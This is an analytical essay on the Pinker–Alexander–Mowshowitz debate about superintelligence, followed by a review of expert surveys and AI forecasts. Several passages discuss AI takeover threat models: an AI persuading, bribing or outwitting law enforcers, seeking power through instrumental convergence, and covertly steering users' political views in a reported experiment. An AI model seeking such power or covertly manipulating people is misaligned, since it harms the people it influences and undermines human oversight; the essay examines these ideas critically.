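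Pinker first argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some kinds of problem well and others badly, and that it is limited by knowledge it can get only by observation and experiment. He thinks people who fear AI instead treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, connects Pinker's interest in mechanisms with his research on regular and irregular verbs.

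### One quantity or many skills

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will become more intelligent than people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that.

He adds that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated the next model. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. Later models solved such problems easily. Forecasters with excellent records were also too cautious. Williams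 mentions a 2022 tournament in which they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

Alexander accepts that AI progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below human level. That is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to stop there, but it doesn't show how much a system above human level could do.

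Alexander also defends the idea of general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds, and suggests that the differences between species may depend largely on the number of neurons. He sees the same pattern across generations of AI models, where the ones that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

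A general factor summarises correlations, so it is compatible with large differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index, while another model beat it at software engineering. The correlation also doesn't show what a given amount of general ability can accomplish. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, the writer Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g* had primed people to imagine a single linear scale across species and machines. People who defended *g* against bad objections may have become too ready to extend it beyond humans.

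In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) objects by asking, "Smarter at what?" By definition, a superintelligence does better at nearly every cognitive task than the person who is best at that task. An AI could meet that standard through a thousand unrelated skills. Pinker's premise therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence, although it could make it slower and more expensive to build if developers had to train each skill separately.

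### What cleverness can save in the laboratory

Pinker is surely right that some knowledge requires experiments. How much this limits an AI depends on how many experiments it needs and whether it can run them at the same time.

Suppose a chemist is looking for the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses. She knows that the highest dose works and that every dose above the lowest effective one works too. Each test takes a week.

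| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Work upwards from the lowest dose | Up to 999 | Up to 19 years |
| Test the middle of the remaining range each week | 10 | 10 weeks |
| Run nine tests a week, dividing the remaining range into ten | 27 | 3 weeks |
| Test every dose at once | 999 | 1 week |

A better method cuts the time from 19 years to ten weeks with the same equipment. No method can guarantee the answer in fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results. More equipment cuts the time further, but nothing in the table cuts it below a week.

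In real research, an experimenter may not know which tests would narrow the range of possible answers. Extra intelligence would help most in such cases, because the hard part is choosing the right experiment. It would help least when each experiment is slow and depends on the result of the last.

Mowshowitz accepts that some things will take time, and warns that ignoring this can be a large mistake. In *The Three AI Pills* he quotes Jack Gallagher, who thinks much of the work that seems to need genius needs patience instead. For example, miniaturising machines to the scale of molecules would take "relentless grinding". Gallagher expects people to run far more experiments in parallel as intelligence gets cheaper, but grants that many results will still have to come one after another. This argument is more modest and much easier to believe than the claim that a superintelligence could work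 everything out from first principles.

### Roundness, pi and chess

The commenter who compared intelligence to roundness also mentioned pi, whose digits never end, although practical calculations need only the first few. The Earth is about 12,742 kilometres across. Calculating its circumference with pi as 3.14 gives an error of about 20 kilometres, and using 3.1416 reduces that to about 94 metres. With ten decimal places the error is about a tenth of a millimetre, so an eleventh would not improve any map. If intelligence is like this, an AI could keep getting more intelligent forever, but the gains would soon stop making a practical difference.

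The commenter didn't know whether the comparison was right or what evidence would support it. One way to test it is to check whether a task has a point at which the result is good enough, as calculating a circumference does. Competitive tasks often have no such point, because the result depends on how much better you are than your opponent.

In chess, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect this score, counting a draw as half a win:

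expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%, a lead of 800 gives 99%, and a lead of 1,200 gives 99.9%. The last 400 points add less than one percentage point because the weaker player already has almost no chance. If an AI's gains against human opponents diminished for the same reason, the humans would already be losing almost every time.

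Some activities leave little room for greater intelligence to help. A careful child can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. Predicting the weather months ahead is limited for a different reason, because disturbances too small to measure grow until they make the forecast useless. Breaking into a computer system or trading shares is more like chess, where there is much more room for greater skill to help. Mowshowitz expects AI to win any sufficiently open competition, which is plausible for activities like these, but a lot of life isn't a competition or isn't open.

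Another version of the premise is that there isn't much left to find. Mowshowitz gives the example that a steak can only be so tender and a lobster so buttery. He partly accepts this for the pleasure a human brain can feel from moment to moment, but rejects it for health and lifespan, where people are obviously far from the limit of what they would like.

### Chips, electricity and consent

Pinker also argues that AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity, and he sees this as a safeguard against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over the power. Robbins sides with Pinker on this point, arguing that Alexander has a low opinion of human nature.

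AI depends on people for electricity, so they can stop an AI if they want to. This protects them less well from an AI that they find useful. A government that had let AI run its tax collection, ports and air defences could still cut the electricity, but it would lose all three. Robots that built power stations would weaken this protection further, though the construction would take years even if the designs were perfect.

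The political obstacle is similar. A law or a planning objection can stop a person with an excellent idea, and a better idea won't remove it. Laws hold back even very clever people because others enforce them. Mowshowitz mocks the hope that a superior intellect would be held back by "your pieces of ink on paper". Whether laws would hold back an AI depends on whether it could persuade, bribe, outwit or replace the enforcers.

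### Talking past each other

Arguments about intelligence easily turn into arguments about doom, as Pinker's November rejoinder shows. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with an ending of the *AI 2027* scenario in which a superintelligence releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points".

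Even if Alexander's argument about successive models shows that AI will become more intelligent than people, it doesn't show that the AI will want to kill anyone. Pinker has long objected to the assumption that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and someone could accept both this objection and Alexander's claim about GPT-9. However, an AI might be extremely dangerous if it were only moderately better than people at virology, so showing that AI can't be omniscient wouldn't rule out the danger.

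Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how to use the word "intelligence". Pinker asks what the mechanism is and which problems it solves, while Alexander looks at the results and sees that newer models solve more problems. Both could be right, since a mechanism with particular strengths can still improve at nearly everything. They would have to forecast performance on a specific task to have a disagreement they could check, such as how many laboratory experiments an AI in 2032 would need to develop a new antibiotic, compared with a human team.

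According to Robbins, the two agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Williams counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics, but critics often treat him as denying that AI is improving rapidly. His predictions from 2022 and 2023 give them some reason to do so.

### Neither omnipotent nor normal

The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. A commentator called Adi, whom Mowshowitz quotes alongside Lee, thinks the first group relies on a motte-and-bailey fallacy. This means making a bold claim, defending only a modest one when challenged, and then returning to the bold claim as if it had been defended.

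In Adi's version, the bold claim is about "Big-S Superintelligence", which is omnipotent by definition. The modest claim is about "small-s superintelligence", which is whatever AI research eventually produces. Someone might say that a superintelligence would cure every disease within a year, and defend this by arguing that AI will soon be better than people at biology. But AI could be better than people at biology and still not cure every disease that quickly. Adi is surprised that people in AI safety don't object to such arguments, since Alexander, one of their best-known writers, also wrote one of the best-known explanations of the fallacy.

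Mowshowitz agrees that some people do this but says the reverse is more common. Critics start from the claim that superintelligence will far outperform humans, note that it wouldn't be omnipotent, and conclude that it would be roughly a normal technology. Adi agrees that this reasoning is equally wrong. Airliners can't cross the Atlantic in a minute, but they still put ocean liners out of business.

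However, Lee has grounds for his suspicion, because "near-omnipotence" seems a fair name for what Mowshowitz describes. Mowshowitz distinguishes superintelligence from omnipotence, but he says that to an unaided human "one should expect it to look a lot like that". He also expects a superintelligence to figure out approximately everything, remarkably quickly, until it reaches the physical limits.

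He thinks it rather likely that an advanced AI could, for example, order parts from a biology laboratory and end up with self-replicating machines, but he has mostly stopped saying so because people attack that claim and use it to dismiss everything else. He compares the AI to James Bond, who may or may not have an amazing gadget but certainly has a gun and shoots well. The gun stands for abilities that people already have, which he thinks would be enough. He can validly argue from this modest claim while privately believing the bold one, as long as his conclusion follows from the modest claim.

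### "Intelligence denialism"

Mowshowitz's term "intelligence denialism" covers several ideas. One is that being smarter doesn't help much, however smart you get. Another is that a mind either has intelligence or lacks it, so all minds reach the same limit. A third is that the limit is a smart human, so a machine could at best imitate one, faster and more cheaply. He says some people even deny what smarter humans visibly accomplish.

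That last idea deserves a harsh name. The others are claims about minds that nobody has observed, and it is odd to accuse people of denying evidence that doesn't exist yet. The term also groups Pinker, who has spent his career studying intelligence, with people who think nerds are useless. The roundness comparison is a reason to doubt only that the benefits of intelligence continue at the same rate, not that intelligence exists or has helped people so far.

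Mowshowitz isn't entirely consistent about this view either. He calls it the central "good reason" for accepting AGI but not superintelligence, yet he also attributes it to an inability to understand that superintelligence is a thing. A commenter on his essay gives a more charitable explanation of their own case. They thought for a year and a half that "super persuasion" made no sense, because it sounded like talking to someone until that person magically agreed. Then a friend pointed out that it also included bribery, blackmail and deception.

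### Persuasion

Persuasion is the ability with the most evidence now. For text conversations, experiments have refuted the common argument, described by Mowshowitz, that even an idealised AI couldn't be more persuasive than a good human persuader.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares their average shift with that of people who chatted about something unrelated.

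| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters every advantage they could think of. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

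In the fourth experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of such claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

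This looks like Bostrom's speed superintelligence on a small scale. The AI used arguments that a person could have found, but it got through many more of them in the same conversation. Whether the advantage comes from speed may make no practical difference to the person being persuaded, but it matters to Pinker's argument because a speed advantage doesn't require a mysterious extra quantity of intelligence.

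When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

To change someone's mind, a chatbot also has to get them talking about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unaltered chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

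Eight weeks of covert argument from an altered chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, and the smaller one could easily be zero. The subject rarely came up in the covert condition. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered chatbot had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%.

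Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% of people who saw them, the effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark persuades much less than a discussion.

Mowshowitz would say that the chatbot was heavily constrained. It could mention basic income at most once in a relevant session and had to avoid suspicion. He expects a highly capable AI to arrange favourable circumstances for itself, by acquiring a human presence or, at worst, by telling a person with an earpiece what to say. No experiment has tested this. The two studies do show that skill at persuasion is different from influence over a population, which depends heavily on how much of their limited attention people will give.

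### A railway for California

As a harder test, Adrien Ecoffet asked whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion, in under ten years, with existing construction technology. The last condition rules out the answer that the AI would invent a better tunnelling machine.

Dean Ball said no, because he didn't think it realistic that AI would reform California's environmental review law and then funnel tens of billions of dollars cleanly through the state's government. Nat McAleese replied that anyone who finds the answer obvious is overconfident.

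The persuasion studies suggest why winning one argument wouldn't be enough. Suppose a fifth of voters had an open conversation with an AI just before a referendum on the railway, and it raised support among them by 21 points. Overall support would rise by about 4 points, which could decide a close vote. If the conversations had happened months earlier and the effect had faded as much as Hackenburg and colleagues found, only about 0.6 points would remain. The railway needs support from legislators, judges, landowners and contractors for ten years, and some of them would lose money by agreeing.

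An AI could keep talking to people and concentrate on a few hundred whose decisions matter most. It could also draft better contracts and spot delays early. None of this requires impossible abilities, and today's models can already do some of it.

Ball doubts that an AI could get the railway through California's politics. Mowshowitz answers that a sufficiently persuasive AI could, but not without incidentally taking over at least the state's government. He is referring to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more power, so AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek it. The two positions are closer than they appear, because in Mowshowitz's scenario California's politics no longer stand in the way. Their underlying disagreement is about whether an AI could become persuasive enough to take over a state, which the railway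 question can't settle.

### Lead into gold

Ramez Naam approvingly quoted a remark that an AI can't turn lead into gold, however high-quality its output is. The remark was about a novel in which an AI becomes all-powerful by discovering a quantum trick for manipulating matter. No such trick exists, and no amount of intelligence would create one.

Turning lead into gold was a poor example of the impossible, though. Lead atoms have 82 protons and gold atoms have 79, so removing three protons from a lead atom makes gold. Alchemists failed because chemical reactions don't change the number of protons. Mowshowitz points out that people had turned lead into gold by 2025, at a prohibitive cost. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that extremely capable AI could quickly build the infrastructure to do it on a larger scale.

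The example supports Mowshowitz's complaint that people call something impossible when they only mean that they can't see how to do it. It also supports the people he criticizes, because knowing how to make gold hasn't made it worth doing. Someone would have to build the equipment and pay for the energy, and gold would lose much of its value if they succeeded. Greenblatt's prediction allows for years of research and construction first, and people would still be mining gold during those years even though the AI knew how to make it.

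## What surveys and forecasts show about who believes what

Surveys are a better guide to what most experts or members of the public believe about AI than the opinions of Pinker, Alexander and Mowshowitz, because these three have argued about it for years. In the newest surveys, experts think that AI will probably matter at least as much as electricity, but that AGI will probably take more than ten years. In older surveys, AI researchers gave somewhat better than even odds that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years.

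### The expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers who answer questions about AI every month. Members of the public also answer, as do "superforecasters", who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

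One question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. In total, they gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, compared with 65.5% from superforecasters. The public expected less.

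Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when they would expect this to happen. AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by the deadline. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

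The experts' 2050 date for AGI assumes that the panel agrees this century, a condition left out by people who quote the date. Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century, the experts' probability of AGI by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, around 2057.

The experts give about a 70% chance of a very large impact by 2040 and about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Most of them seem to agree with the roboticist who relies on AI at work but thinks a machine as broadly competent as a person is decades away.

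The panelists might give earlier dates for the technology itself, because half of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, and people may argue about that long after somebody builds it. A footnote to the institute's post also describes the question differently, as AI that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who had that standard in mind was forecasting something close to superintelligence. The panelists answered almost four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

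Experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

A mistake in the panel's first report, in 2025, shows how much the exact question matters. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. It reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected both the report and its announcement after readers objected, according to the comments on Forecasting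 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Economists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

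On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Every group also forecast US economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth in the five years before 2050.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company and policy staff | 3.0% | 5.3% |
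| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| The public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario goes beyond AGI because it includes robots that can help in any home or factory. Even so, the economists expected it to add only about one percentage point to annual growth. Over 25 years, that would make the economy about 27% larger than it would otherwise be, which is a large gain but far less than the explosive growth that some theorists discuss.

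The economists did expect large changes in measures other than growth. With rapid progress, their median forecast was that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in that scenario. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. In a later LEAP survey, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters associated rapid progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

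Karger and colleagues also calculated that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy comes more from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI than from different expectations about how good AI will get. This is the strongest survey evidence that the AGI and impact claims are separate in practice as well as in logic. It also means that a much better AI model wouldn't settle the argument among economists.

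Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the economists in the final sample came from the list of famous economists. The economists who answered were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, though correcting for this made little difference to the results.

### AI company staff

The heads of AI companies make much bolder predictions than these. In 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

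Employees of AI companies do not necessarily agree with one another. Karger and colleagues randomly selected staff from companies that develop or apply the most advanced models, and 27 of them were in the final sample. That is too few to say much about, so most results combine them with the 25 policy researchers. This combined group disagreed more than any other about how likely slow progress was. A quarter of its members gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The group's overall growth forecast of 3% is also hard to reconcile with a general belief that AI will soon be better than almost everyone at almost everything.

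### The public

Members of the public were more cautious than the experts in the LEAP survey, but not dismissive. Their average level for AI in 2040 was 7.25, a little above credit cards. When the institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, the public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

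In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public gave a 59% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, almost the same as the economists. This does not necessarily contradict Mowshowitz's estimate that most people have taken none of his three pills, because respondents were paid to read descriptions of what AI might do and give each a probability. Someone who has never thought about AI will still give a number under those conditions, and may forget the subject the next day.

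### AI researchers on the step to superintelligence

Older surveys are more useful for the superintelligence claim because they asked about it directly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012 and 2013 poll of 170 people from four groups, one of which was the hundred most cited authors in AI. The poll defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

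That was a big change from a few years earlier. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth summer project, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to assume that human-level AI existed and estimate how likely it was to be followed by AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put a similar question to some of their 2,778 respondents, all of them researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

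| Who answered | Within 2 years of human-level AI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the 2012–13 poll | 10% | 75% |
| People at conferences on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| The most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The 75% figure depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, and they were far more confident than the most cited authors, who gave only 29.

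The median respondent in every group thought a jump to superintelligence within two years was unlikely. The researchers in 2023 also gave a 40% chance that it wouldn't have happened after thirty years. The AGI-only position is therefore a respectable minority view among them.

Even these answers may exaggerate belief in superintelligence. In 2023 the question was about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", with a note in brackets that this meant vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that matched a good accountant for a thousandth of the salary would qualify. Someone who expects AI to level off at human ability and then become very cheap could therefore give a high probability.

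In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), another group of 299 researchers assessed the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Of these researchers, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely.

### Why two dates for human-level AI are 69 years apart

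Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways and got forecasts 69 years apart, so people can cite the survey in support of very different opinions about AGI. One group of 1,714 researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Another 774 researchers estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

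An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that were better than people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

Sarma and colleagues write that the milestone with the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. This would explain the gap, but it doesn't match the wording of the question. The instructions in both versions were to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

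Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the 69-year difference, but the questions that came first are a plausible one. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating everything. Researchers asked about tasks didn't answer those questions first and may have pictured something more typical. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which might explain a few years of the difference but hardly all of it.

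The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one survey. Smaller changes of wording also matter. Researchers who were asked in which year human-level AI would reach a certain probability gave it an even chance within 17 years of the survey, compared with 34 years for those who were asked how probable it was by certain years. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another survey, in which lay people's estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded.

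Most of these researchers probably didn't have a firm date in mind, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The 2047 date is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The change since 2022 is better evidence about opinion, because the researchers gave earlier dates for both questions.

### How AI experts cluster

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field found "tool" and "agent" clusters among 111 AI experts. The clusters are about risk, but two of the survey's statements are close to the AGI claim. 27% of the experts agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about".

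Neither statement measures the claim very well. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, so an expert could expect AGI in the usual sense soon and still doubt that existing methods would meet Field's definition. The statement about worrying combines a date with a judgement about priorities.

Safety researchers were much more confident in existing methods than other experts were. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers. Field also found that the experts least worried about AI knew least about safety research, and suggests that explaining the basic ideas would help. That might help, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

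### Forecasts that have come due

AI reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, though superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance. It failed the hardest problem, but a year later several AI systems got full marks, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

People in the same tournament were wrong about more than the Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores AI later achieved on three other tests.

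| Test | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event given a 9% chance will sometimes happen even if the forecaster is good. But if the three results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about 0.13%, that all three would happen. The specialists' forecasts would imply about 2.3%, 17 times higher. The results are not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all three scores. Even so, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

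*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament spent four months trying to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed its views on AI much.

Experts have been especially bad at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their estimate as 60% by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about four percentage points a year, but AI did it in little more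 than one year.

Forecasters don't always expect too little, however. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about AI's progress in 2025, the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. These forecasters' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as typical of junior people in the AI safety community. Their success is a reason to take them seriously, but people can forecast next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about 2030.

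Events have so far moved more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that they are moving at 70 to 90% of the predicted speed. At that rate, something expected two years after the scenario's publication would take between 27 and 34 months. This is a self-assessment by the team that wrote the scenario, but an error of this size is small compared with those of the superforecasters.

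Forecasters also change their minds in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks well-known individuals, who mostly moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By September 2026 it was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and concludes that none of them seems especially reliable.

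AI's record on mathematics and benchmarks is a good reason to distrust late forecasts for AGI, at least those from people the results surprised. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Teenagers win gold medals at the Olympiad every year, so someone who expects AI to level off near the best humans could have predicted AI's medal with confidence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence because no human had managed it, but it is one achievement in a field where computers can check the answers.

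Few forecasts of superintelligence have reached their predicted dates. Gizmodo mentions one by Elon Musk, who said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. By most people's standards it wasn't, but a missed date doesn't show that superintelligence will never arrive.

### Testing whether the answers form a ladder

All eight combinations of answers about impact, AGI and superintelligence are logically possible, but people might still accept the stronger claims only if they also accept the weaker ones. Psychologists and sociologists test for this pattern by checking whether a set of questions forms a Guttman scale, in which everyone who says yes to a harder question also says yes to all the easier ones. Arithmetic roughly fits this pattern, since nearly everyone who can do long division can also subtract.

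To run the test, a researcher asks the same people about all three claims and counts each combination of answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Impact | AGI | Superintelligence | Fits the ladder? | People (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 30 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 14 |
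| No | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | No | 3 |

Here 80 of the 100 people fit the ladder. The usual measure of fit, the coefficient of reproducibility, counts how many answers would have to change for everyone to fit:

reproducibility = 1 − (answers that would have to change / all answers)

Each of the other 20 people would have to change one answer, and there are 300 answers in all, so the result is 1 − 20/300 = 0.93. By convention, anything above 0.9 counts as a Guttman scale.

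That convention is too lenient for only three questions. In the invented survey, 84 people accept the impact claim, 43 the AGI claim and 38 the superintelligence claim. If those answers were unrelated, about 71 people in 100 would fit the ladder by chance, and reproducibility would still be just above 0.9. In the survey 80 fit, which suggests a weak ladder at best. Most of those who don't fit gave the roboticist's answers, accepting impact and superintelligence but not that AGI is near.

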